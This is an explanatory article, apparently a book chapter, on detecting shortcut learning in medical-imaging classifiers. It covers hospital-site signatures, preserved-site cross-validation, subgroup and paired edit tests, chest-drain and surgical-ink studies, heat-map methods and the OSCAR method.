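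Such comparisons are imprecise because few slides carry most of the marks. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, examined a public test set of 24 slides and found that four of them contained 70% of the annotated area. If slide *i* contains an area *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, the effective number of slides is

(Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>)² / Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>²

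which equals 24 if the area is evenly spread, and was 6.2 here. The uncertainty interval for a detector's overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was almost 0.4 wide. A team shouldn't choose a detector because it scored a few hundredths higher than another. It should try the candidates on its own slides, with every pen colour its pathologists use, and have somebody look at the results.

Laboratories can keep the information that the pen marks record. The program by Schüffler and colleagues took 15 minutes to turn the outlines on all their slides into digital annotations, compared with five hours by hand. Developers can train a model with these annotations as long as they remove the ink from the images.

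### Keeping hospitals apart

The hospital that a slide came from remains recognisable even when ink is carefully excluded. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied slides of six types of cancer from more than 3,000 patients in the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection with contributions from many hospitals. A pathologist outlined the tumour on every slide to exclude ink and other artefacts, and the networks received only tiles from inside the outlines.

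The networks could still tell one hospital from the rest, with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998 depending on the cancer. A model given only clinical facts about the patients and their tumours averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients are unlikely to explain most of this. *Biased data, biased AI* supports the finding with 8,579 slides from over 140 institutions. Features from a network trained to classify cancers identified the institution with more than 86% accuracy, and even features from a network trained on non-medical pictures reached 70%.

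One likely cause is the dye, whose colour and strength vary between laboratories. Programs can adjust all slides to similar colours, a step called stain normalisation. Howard and colleagues tried several versions, and the average AUC for recognising the hospital stayed above 0.85 for every cancer. In a separate experiment with slides from a single hospital, they changed the colours of 23 slides by at most 5%. A network identified the altered slides with an AUC of 1.00, and the most effective normalisation method reduced this to 0.934.

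To find out whether traces of the hospital in the images had inflated diagnostic models' scores, researchers compared two versions of threefold cross-validation. Developers using this method divide the patients into three groups, or folds, train a model on two folds and test it on the third, and repeat this until each fold has been the test set. In the standard version, patients from one hospital could be in all three folds, while in what the researchers call preserved-site cross-validation, all patients from a hospital were in the same fold.

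They did this for 58 patient and tumour features, including mutations and survival. Keeping the hospitals apart reduced the AUC by 0.069 on average, and individual changes ranged from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict with hospitals mixed, 51 had a lower AUC with hospitals apart, and 20 could no longer be predicted better than chance.

| Feature | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals apart |
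|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mucus-producing type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| RHOA gene mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Three-year survival without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |

Predictions of features that pathologists can see under a microscope mostly stayed accurate. The grade of head and neck tumours, for example, was as predictable as before. One would expect this if the networks relied on traces of the hospital when the tissue contained little useful information.

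Hospital traces may not explain the whole decline. Some mutations were rare, so their AUCs vary a lot by chance, and a real biological link that exists at only one hospital also disappears when that hospital is kept apart. The researchers looked for more direct evidence that networks use hospital traces in breast cancer slides from the University of Chicago, the only contributor where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with hospitals mixed wrongly predicted African ancestry there more often than networks trained with hospitals apart. This is consistent with networks using hospital traces, but the comparison included only 20 patients, three of whom had European ancestry. The statistical test used 2,206 tiles from these patients, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

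### How the splitting procedure works

Assigning hospitals to folds at random could put most of the diseased patients into one fold. Howard and colleagues therefore treat the split as an optimisation problem. Let *n*<sub>*s,f*</sub> be the number of patients from hospital *s* in class *f*, such as diseased or healthy, and let *m*<sub>*s,c*</sub> be 1 if the hospital is in fold *c* and 0 if it isn't. With *k* folds, the program chooses the assignment that minimises

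Σ<sub>*f,c*</sub> (Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *m*<sub>*s,c*</sub> *n*<sub>*s,f*</sub> − Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *n*<sub>*s,f*</sub> / *k*)²

on the condition that every hospital is in exactly one fold. The first term in the brackets is the number of patients of a class that the fold receives, and the second is its fair share.

Suppose six hospitals contribute 210 diseased and 990 healthy patients. An even split into three folds would put 70 diseased and 330 healthy patients in each.

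| Hospital | Diseased | Healthy | Disease rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| B | 12 | 188 | 6% |
| C | 45 | 105 | 30% |
| D | 23 | 227 | 9.2% |
| E | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| F | 30 | 170 | 15% |

There are only 90 ways to divide six hospitals into three groups, so a short program can try them all. The best division pairs each high-rate hospital with a lower-rate one.

| Fold | Diseased | Healthy | Disease rate | Squared error |
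|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 72 | 328 | 18% | 2² + 2² = 8 |
| C and D | 68 | 332 | 17% | 2² + 2² = 8 |
| E and F | 70 | 330 | 17.5% | 0 |

The total error is 16. Pairing A with C and B with D would raise the error to 16,900 and give those two folds disease rates of 30% and 7.8%. With dozens of hospitals there are too many combinations to try one by one, so the researchers used commercial optimisation software.

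In their study, the procedure distributed the classes as evenly as an ordinary split for 32 of the 58 features. It left large imbalances for seven, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed data. For one of these seven, a single fold held more than three quarters of the patients because one organisation had supplied most of them, and the only way to correct that is to split the organisation's patients between folds.

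Even when folds have similar disease rates, the hospitals within a fold can have different ones. In the example, A has 60 of the 72 diseased patients in its fold and 140 of the 328 healthy ones, so a model that could only distinguish A from B would have an AUC of 0.70 if it scored A's patients higher. This could happen if A used the same scanner as C, where disease is also common. Developers should therefore report the AUC within each held-back hospital as well as for the whole fold.

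The shortcut can also be learned in training. Disease rates range from 9% to 30% across C, D, E and F, so a network trained on them can still learn to use the hospital to predict the disease. UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts* recommends distributing outcomes evenly across all the hospitals in the training data, or keeping hospitals apart if that isn't possible. In the example, balancing the outcomes would mean discarding healthy patients from B, D, E and F until their disease rates matched the 30% at A and C. B would lose about 85% of its healthy patients. Compton and colleagues found that this kind of balancing has mixed results.

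## Testing a trained model with and without the mark

Cleaning and balancing the data rarely remove every clue, so after training, developers need to check whether the model relies on the marks that remain. The subgroup test measures the model's performance separately on scans with and without a mark. The paired edit test runs the model on two versions of the same scan, edited so that only the mark differs. Both tests need only the model's scores, so a hospital can use them on a commercial product whose inner workings it can't see.

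### The subgroup test

The developers divide the test scans by the mark, using the inventory, and compare the sensitivity in the two groups:

P(flagged | disease, mark) − P(flagged | disease, no mark)

They do the same for false alarms:

P(flagged | no disease, mark) − P(flagged | no disease, no mark)

If a model treats the mark as a sign of disease, both differences are positive. The model detects more of the diseased patients with the mark than without it, and raises more false alarms among healthy patients with the mark. If the model treats the mark as a sign of health, as with the colour patches on images of harmless moles, both differences are negative.

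The AUC needs more care because it depends on which healthy scans the developers use for comparison. The signature detector from the first example illustrates this. In its test set, 95 of the 100 cancer scans and 10 of the 100 healthy ones were signed.

| Cancer scans | Healthy scans | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.925 |
| Signed | All | 0.95 |
| Unsigned | All | 0.45 |
| Signed | Signed | 0.50 |
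| Unsigned | Unsigned | 0.50 |

The second and third rows show which patients the model would miss. The last two show how well it does when the signature can't help, which in this case is no better than guessing. Both comparisons are useful, but developers have to say which one they made.

The smallest group of scans limits the test's precision. Suppose a model catches 90% of 200 marked cancers and 70% of 20 unmarked ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.105, so the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap runs from roughly 0 to 40 percentage points. If every cancer scan carries the mark, the test can't measure sensitivity on unmarked scans.

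### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The best-known subgroup test concerns collapsed lungs, which doctors commonly treat with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air around the lung. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined an existing network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. When it flagged a film, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without.

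About 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the overall AUC of 0.87 mostly reflects performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. A collapsed lung can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The relevant figure for a program meant to alert doctors to unnoticed collapses is the AUC of 0.77 for cases without a drain.

The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. If the researchers ranked both groups against the same films without a collapse, the overall AUC must be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs. That average is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91, but the published figure is 0.87. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists drains on 1,692 of the 2,665 collapsed lungs in its NIH test set, or 63%. That share would give 0.88, though the two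 test sets may not be the same. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion because the gap between the groups is so large.

Pedersen and colleagues themselves found a much smaller gap (0.840 with drains and 0.812 without) in a model trained on images and text. They also found mistakes in the drain records. A program had produced the records for films without a collapsed lung, and it had missed a drain in three of the five films that the researchers inspected and present as examples. Five films are too few to estimate an error rate, but such mistakes can make a model seem to rely on a shortcut less than it does. For example, a model might catch 90% of marked cancers and 50% of unmarked ones. If one in five of the cancers recorded as unmarked actually carries the mark, the measured sensitivity in that group rises to 58%, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32.

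### Differences between marked and unmarked patients

A gap between the groups doesn't prove that the model uses the mark, because marked patients may be sicker and their disease easier to see. If doctors outline the most suspicious melanomas in ink, for example, a network that ignored the ink would still catch more of the outlined ones. Chest drains could bias the comparison in either direction. Doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse, but the lung then expands again, and there may be little of the collapse left to see on the next film.

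Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report that the hip-fracture model by Gale's team had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall, but only 90.0% for fractures that were hard to see. This gap has nothing to do with marks.

Patients without the disease help to show whether a model uses the mark or marked patients are merely sicker. If the model uses the mark, it should give marked patients higher scores even when they don't have the disease. If marked patients are merely sicker, the mark should go with higher scores only among patients who have the disease. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a model's scores for a collapsed lung were consistently higher on films with drains, whether or not the lung had collapsed. This is good but not conclusive evidence of a shortcut, because a patient with a drain but no collapsed lung usually has something else wrong with the chest.

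Developers can also make the groups more alike before comparing them. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) samples the same mix of findings and labels from each demographic group it compares, so that differences in the patients' diseases aren't mistaken for differences in the model's performance. The same approach works for marked and unmarked scans if both groups contain enough patients with each finding.

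Subgroups overlap, so it may take several adjustments to find the cause of a gap in performance. *Slicing Through Bias* tested whether drains explained a gap between men and women by repeating the comparison on test sets in which both sexes had drains equally often. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, adjusted for breast density, race and age together, and its model was still more likely to miss abnormalities that appeared as distorted breast tissue.

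### The Warwick study

The subgroup test can also reveal shortcuts other than marks. The University of Warwick news item under which the sign-off story appeared describes an example, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*. The study used data on 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer to examine models that predict biomarkers, such as gene mutations, from microscope slides. The shortcuts it describes are correlated biological features.

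For example, colorectal cancers with a mutation in the BRAF gene often also have microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model trained to detect one may therefore learn to detect the other. MSI predicts a good response to immunotherapy, while doctors treat the BRAF mutation with drugs that block its effects, so a model that confuses the two could lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

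The researchers measured how well models predicted one biomarker among patients who were alike in a second biomarker, the number of mutations, tumour grade (a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cancer looks) or another such trait. The AUC often fell considerably. In their replies to the journal's reviewers, the researchers reported that the AUC for TP53 mutations in breast cancer was 0.84 for all patients and about 0.73 within each grade.

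One reviewer suspected that differences between populations might explain such results. The team repeated the analysis with 717 White patients, and the AUC for the oestrogen receptor still fell, from 0.85 overall to 0.66 for grade 1 tumours. But they trained a separate model for each grade in these analyses, so smaller training sets may explain part of the fall.

After another reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to the chosen models, the researchers tried features from TITAN, a network pre-trained on 330,000 slides and the accompanying reports. For TP53 in endometrial cancer, a simple model using these features had an AUC of 0.83 for all patients and 0.77 for those with high-grade tumours. The AUCs fell to 0.61 and 0.53 in a second collection of slides, where the link between grade and mutation was different, so the problem is not confined to one type of model.

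Developers can also copy the study's comparison with a simple baseline. On some tasks, the AI models scored just over 80%, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record, scored around 75%. *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (The Pathologist, 2026) also notes that models using only the grade sometimes came close to complex AI systems. For a mark, the equivalent baseline is the AUC from the mark alone. If that is 0.73, as for the colour patches, a diagnostic model's AUC of 0.78 on the same data is weak evidence of diagnostic skill.

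### The paired edit test

In the subgroup test, marked and unmarked scans come from different patients. The paired edit test avoids this problem by changing the mark on the same patient's scan. Researchers made this kind of edit when they added false notes to pathology slides.

Let *s*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) be the model's score for scan *i*, and *s*(*x*′<sub>*i*</sub>) its score for the edited version. For *n* scans,

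mean change = (1/*n*) Σ [*s*(*x*′<sub>*i*</sub>) − *s*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)]

Let *d* be 1 if the score is high enough for the model to flag the scan and 0 otherwise. Then

share of flips = (1/*n*) Σ |*d*(*x*′<sub>*i*</sub>) − *d*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)|

The mean change in score does not determine how many decisions flip. A mark that raises every score by 0.05 flips only the decisions that were just below the threshold, while a mark that raises some scores and lowers others can flip many decisions with a mean change of zero. Some researchers average the size of the changes so that rises and falls don't cancel out, but almost any edit then gives a result above zero, so such a result may be meaningless.

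Developers should run the test separately on diseased and healthy patients, because a flipped prediction means a missed disease in a diseased patient and a false alarm in a healthy one. They should also test both adding and removing the mark, since the results can differ.

Editing an image can change the model's score for reasons unrelated to the mark. A pasted mark may have unnaturally sharp edges or cover part of the disease, and a painted-out area may be too smooth. The test therefore needs a meaningless edit as a control, of the same size, made in the same way and preferably in the same place. If the team pastes a ring of ink around a mole, for example, the control could be a ring of ordinary skin copied from another photograph.

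### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose developers take one photograph of a harmless mole from each of 200 patients and make two edited versions of it, one with ink and one with the control edit. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Measure | Ink | Control edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change in melanoma score | +0.12 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| Decisions flipped | 38 (19%) | 8 (4%) | 15 points |

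To get a confidence interval for the mean effect of the ink, they subtract the control change from the ink change for each photograph. If these 200 differences have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.18, the standard error is 0.18 / √200, or 0.013. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.013, or about 0.075 to 0.125.

For the flips, the developers count the photographs on which the two edits had different results. Suppose 33 flipped only with the ink, three only with the control edit, and five with both. The difference is (33 − 3) / 200, or 15 percentage points, and its standard error is

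√[33 + 3 − (33 − 3)² / 200] / 200 ≈ 0.028

This gives an interval of about 9.5 to 20.5 points. Without the control, the developers would have attributed all 19% to the ink. Both formulas assume one photograph per patient. If no decision had flipped in 200 pairs, the 3/*n* limit from the inventory would give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the true rate.

### Surgical ink and scale bars

Researchers can also add a mark to the patient instead of the image. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), by Winkler, Fink and colleagues, tested a network this way on 130 skin lesions, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. The team photographed the lesions without ink and again after marking the skin with a violet surgical pen, then cropped the marked images by hand to remove the ink. The network was approved for medical use in Europe and had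 been trained on more than 120,000 images. The lesion counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Photographs | Melanomas caught | Sensitivity | Moles wrongly flagged | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 95.7% | 17 of 107 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 100% | 58 of 107 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 100% | 3 of 107 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

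Ink more than tripled the false alarms. The AUC hardly reflects this because every lesion in the second row had ink. If ink raises the scores of moles and melanomas alike, their ranking changes little, but many more moles cross the threshold. In a clinic where only some lesions have ink, the ranking would get worse too, since an inked mole could score higher than a melanoma without ink.

Without ink, the network still caught 22 of the 23 melanomas, so it could recognise melanoma by other means. With so few melanomas, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of sensitivity. The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training data. That would explain the result, but an edit test can't show how a model came to respond to a mark.

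The cropped images produced only three false alarms, compared with 17 for the photographs without ink, so cropping must have done more than undo the effect of the ink, perhaps because the lesion filled more of the image. Measuring the effect of the ink alone would require cropping the photographs without ink in the same way.

Real ink looks natural, but a second photograph may also differ in lighting, angle or focus. Comparing two photographs without ink would show how much the score varies because of these differences alone. Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues used sequential photographs of the same lesions to study how a certified network handles such variation in *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*.

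Adding the mark digitally removes the need for a second photograph. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues tested a network approved for sale on 130 lesions, with and without superimposed scale bars that imitated those of different manufacturers. A team that uses several manufacturers' equipment should test each bar separately, because some designs can change a network's output when others don't.

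### Colour patches removed and pasted in

Nauta and colleagues used the skin photographs in which colour patches appeared only beside benign lesions, and edited them both to add patches and to remove them. To remove a patch, they covered it with a mask and had a second network fill the masked area with skin. They had to enlarge the masks first, because any coloured edge left uncovered might have led this network to restore the patch.

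They also copied patches from benign images into malignant ones and discarded the images in which the patch overlapped the lesion, leaving 361 images. The "change" columns give the average absolute change in score. The last two columns are for a second classifier, which the researchers trained after painting out the patches in the training data.

| Edit | Change, original classifier | Flips, original | Change, retrained classifier | Flips, retrained |
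|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch removed from benign images | 0.268 | 21.1% | 0.044 | 0.6% |
| Patch pasted into malignant images | 0.462 | 69.5% | 0.206 | 33.5% |

Adding patches to the malignant images cut the original classifier's sensitivity from 88.6% to 19.1%. A test that only removed patches would have seriously underestimated the danger, because the classifier still labeled most benign images benign without them.

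The researchers used two controls. In the first, they painted over random areas of images without patches, which lowered sensitivity from 90.2% to 87.0% and changed specificity by about two points. The few large drops in score occurred mainly when the paint covered part of the lesion, and sometimes when it erased a ruler. In the second, they painted skin over the exact areas where they had pasted the patches. This did not produce the large drops that the patches had, so the patches themselves, rather than the loss of what they covered, had changed the scores.

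The study also shows how much the two tests can differ. The original classifier correctly classified 99.9% of benign images with patches but only 53.7% of those without, a gap of 46 points. Removing the patches lowered the first figure to 78.8%, which closed about 21 points of the gap. The researchers suggest that the lesions photographed with patches may have been easier to recognise as harmless. These images may also share a source, with a particular camera or lighting that the classifier could still recognise after the edit.

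Retraining worked well for benign images but only partly for malignant ones. The second classifier's training data had no patches, so it can't have learned to associate them with harmless moles, yet pasted patches still reduced its sensitivity from 83.9% to 51.2%. The researchers think it may have reacted unpredictably to an object it had never seen. A changed prediction in an edit test can therefore come from unfamiliarity as well as from a learned shortcut. Either is a problem if new patients' images will contain patches, but the remedies differ. A model that has never seen a mark may need training examples of it on both diseased and healthy scans.

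### Generated counterfactual images

Painting out a mark works for a patch at the edge of a photograph, but less well for a drain that crosses the lungs. Generative models, which learn from examples to produce realistic images, can fill in what the drain hides. They can produce a counterfactual image, an estimate of what a scan would have looked like if one thing had been different.

This lets developers test marks that lie across the organ, and qualities of the whole image, such as the look of a bedside X-ray. They can also vary the mark and the disease independently. From one chest X-ray, they could generate four versions, with and without a drain and with and without a collapsed lung. If the model's score changes with the drain but not with the collapsed lung, the model relies on the drain. A collection of real films might contain very few patients with one of the four combinations.

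The generator may have learned the same association as the diagnostic model. If most films without drains in its training data also show no collapse, it may expand the lung as it removes the drain. The diagnostic model's score would then fall because the collapse is gone, and the developers would wrongly attribute the fall to the missing drain. They can reduce this risk by letting the generator change only the area around the drain, and by subtracting one image from the other to see what else has changed. Radiologists should also check the pairs without knowing which image is the original.

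This test also needs a control, in which the developers have the generator reproduce the scan without removing anything and measure how much the score changes. Even good counterfactual images show only what influences the model. The developers still need films of real patients with an untreated collapse to measure the model's accuracy on them.

### Marks that nobody thought to test

Developers can run the subgroup test or a targeted edit test only for a mark that somebody has already thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem when a radiologist reviewed films that the network had misclassified and noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. The team only then recorded which films showed drains and compared the groups.

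They also tried to automate the search. For the films of collapsed lungs, they grouped films for which the network computed similar numbers just before its final score, then looked for groups with high and low error rates. Drains appeared on 17% of the films in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group, so a person comparing the groups would probably have noticed the difference. On X-rays of arms and hands, the same method hardly separated films with metal implants, which made up 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

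*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a difficulty with this kind of search. Training tends to make a network discard variation irrelevant to its task, so a subtle difference in image quality may leave little trace in those numbers even if it causes errors. This problem should matter less for shortcuts, because a network can't use a mark without representing it in some form.

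Reviewing a model's errors also works only if the model makes some. The signature detector made 15 errors on its test set. It missed five cancers, all on unsigned scans, and flagged ten healthy scans, all of them signed. Anyone who looked at these scans together would probably spot the pattern. If the clinic had signed every cancer scan and no others, the detector would have made no errors on the test set.

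## What heat maps and internal probes can show

Even when a model makes no errors to review, developers can examine how it produces its scores. A heat map colours each part of a scan by how strongly that part influenced the score, and a probe is a small classifier that shows what information a network's inner layers contain. Most of these methods need access to the network itself, which a hospital rarely has for a commercial product.

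### Computing a heat map

The simplest method measures how much the score changes when one pixel becomes slightly brighter. If *F*(*x*) is the network's score for scan *x*, the heat at pixel *i* is the derivative

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = ∂*F*(*x*) / ∂*x*<sub>*i*</sub>

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score from 0.800 to 0.803, the derivative is about 0.3. The calculation used to adjust the weights during training can also compute the derivatives for all pixels at once, so a computer doesn't have to test each pixel separately.

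Programs often display only the size of the derivative, so the map doesn't show whether a pixel supports or contradicts the diagnosis. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* points out this limitation. The derivative also describes only small changes. Slightly brightening one point of ink leaves a signature recognizable, so the heat there can be close to zero even when the signature alone determines the score.

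Other methods use a network's later layers. Many image networks end with a set of coarse grids, often 7 by 7 squares, each of which responds to a different pattern. The network averages each grid, multiplies the averages by weights and adds them up. If *f*<sub>*k*</sub>(*u*,*v*) is the value of grid *k* in square (*u*,*v*), and *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is the weight of that grid, the heat in the square is

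*M*(*u*,*v*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub> *f*<sub>*k*</sub>(*u*,*v*)

The average of *M* over all 49 squares, plus a constant, is the network's score before conversion to a probability, so the map shows how much each square contributes to the score. Grad-CAM, a popular extension, works for networks with other final layers because it calculates the weights from derivatives. It normally discards negative values. These maps are blurry because, on a film of 224 by 224 pixels, each square covers 32 by 32 pixels and also reflects some of the area around it.

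### Noticing a corner marker

A blog post by a member of Zech's team, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, shows how a reviewer can use such a map. He calculated the probability of disease that each of the 49 squares implied, and coloured the square according to

ln(*p*<sub>square</sub> / *p*<sub>baseline</sub>)

where the baseline is the share of all films with the disease. With a baseline of 1.2%, a square that implies 2.4% gets +0.69 and one that implies 0.6% gets −0.69.

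On one film of an enlarged heart, the heart had high values, as it should, but so did the word "PORTABLE" and the side marker. On another patient's film, taken with a fixed machine, the heart again raised the score, but the squares around the marker lowered it. The reviewer concluded that the network detected enlarged hearts and then adjusted its estimate for the type of machine. Grad-CAM would not have shown the marker's effect on the second film, because the values around it were negative.

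The pneumonia films were more worrying. The network gave one patient with signs of pneumonia a score of 5%, higher than 97.5% of the films in the dataset. The lower edge of the image contributed most to that score, while two of the most suspicious areas in the right lung lowered it. Someone reviewing the network's errors would probably have skipped this film, because the network had correctly ranked a sick patient near the top.

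These are a few selected films, and the dataset doesn't record which of them came from portable machines, so he couldn't check how closely the word was associated with disease. The maps give reason to suspect that the network uses the word and the marker. Covering both and scoring the films again would test this.

### How well heat maps locate disease

A reviewer who distrusts a model because its heat map highlights areas outside the disease assumes that the map would have highlighted the disease if the network had used it. Published tests give little support for this. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, cites a benchmark by Cerekci and colleagues in which Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the lesion in 41% of images (a "pointing game" score of 0.41). When the hottest point misses the lesion, the map may be inaccurate or the network may have relied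 on something else, and neither the score nor a developer looking at the map can distinguish the two.

Lesions are even harder to locate with heat maps in 3D scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional 3D network, 50 from each of three datasets. Only 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion, and none pointed accurately to the lesion's core.

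Five of the 14 mammography studies assessed only whether their heat maps looked plausible, and none tested whether the maps affected radiologists' readings or workflow.

### Tests with planted marks

To check whether a heat map is right, researchers need a network whose shortcut they already know. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) produced such networks by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of the training images. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For the hand X-rays, the task was to estimate the child's stage of development, and the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

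The researchers confirmed the shortcut with, in effect, a paired edit test. They added the mark to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the marked class. They classed a network as faulty if more than 85% switched, and as sound if fewer than 10% did for every mark and class.

The table gives results for four kinds of heat map on the hand X-rays with the tag. Each number measures how visually similar two maps are. Identical maps score 1, and the researchers regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

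| Maps compared | Plain derivative | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged films, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged films, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks on untagged films | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Heat on a mark is weak evidence that a network uses it. The maps of the faulty network did highlight the tag (first row), but the maps of a network that ignored the tag highlighted it almost as much. With the dog photographs, the plain derivative even matched the ideal map slightly better for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71).

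The third row represents a reviewer who doesn't suspect the tag and happens to look only at films without it. The researchers conclude that the maps would not alert this reviewer. For three of the four methods, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar, but a reviewer could hardly use this difference, because developers don't normally have a sound network for comparison and nothing on an untagged film could point to the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

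Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers, from 1 (definitely would not recommend it for use) to 5 (definitely would). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Besides SmoothGrad heat maps, the study tested a ranking of the most influential training images and TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as a tag, affects a class. These are the median ratings of the faulty classifier:

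| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The heat maps may have raised some doubts, but participants rejected the classifier only if they knew about possible shortcuts and had TCAV. Radiologists would know better than these participants which parts of an X-ray matter, but they would have to find a fault that nobody had described to them.

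In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection, after adding one of three faults to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the diseased films: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting cover over the bottom of the image. The test films had the same fault in the same proportion. The AUC rose with the proportion and was almost 1 when every diseased film had the fault, so the test score did not reveal the problem.

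The researchers compared six methods by the share of the fault's pixels that were among the hottest 10% of the image. They also checked whether the heat map changed when they added or removed the fault. SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP estimates how much each patch of an image matters by hiding patches in different combinations and measuring the effect. Attri-Net is a network that makes its diagnosis from its own heat maps. SHAP was excellent at finding the tag but weak at finding the thin lines, which don't fit neatly into patches. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did poorly, and guided backpropagation highlighted the faults about as much whether or not the network had learned to use them.

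The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sun and colleagues measured heat only on films where adding the fault had reversed the prediction, and their program was given the pixels to check. They showed that some methods can locate a shortcut after an edit has revealed it, while Adebayo and colleagues also examined whether anyone would find it without knowing where to look. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP or Attri-Net, which might do better in that situation too. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task.

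### Finding a repeated wrong reason

If hundreds of heat maps have a hot spot in the same corner, the network probably relies on that corner regularly, which is worth investigating, whereas a single odd map may be an accident. Developers can search for such patterns by clustering the heat maps. They shrink all the maps to the same size, measure how much each pair differs and use a program to group the similar ones. A person then needs to examine only a few scans from each group.

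Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced a clustering method in 2019 to find "Clever Hans" predictors, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) write in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that clustering can find such shortcuts without prior knowledge of them.

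Clustering the heat maps would work well in the sign-off case if the doctor always signed in the same corner. The signed scans would form a group even if the model had classified all of them correctly, and the size of the group would show roughly how many scans were affected. Signatures in different places might not form a group. Clustering also picks up harmless patterns, such as whether a scan shows the left or right breast, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide which groups are a problem. It can't find a mark that the heat maps don't highlight.

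### OSCAR

Some shortcuts don't depend on a visible mark. For instance, a network can often recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray and use it to predict disease if one sex has more disease in the training data. Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR, a statistical method for detecting and locating such shortcuts.

It requires three networks. One is the model under examination. Another learns the same diagnosis from a training set in which the disease is equally common in both sexes, and a third learns to predict sex. The method then works as follows:

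1. Compute a heat map from each network for every test image.
2. Divide the images into the same regions, using a grid, for example, and average the heat in each region.
3. Rank the regions of each image from most to least important.
4. Take each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking per network.
5. Measure how similar the examined model's ranking is to that of the sex network, after allowing for the similarity of both to the balanced model.

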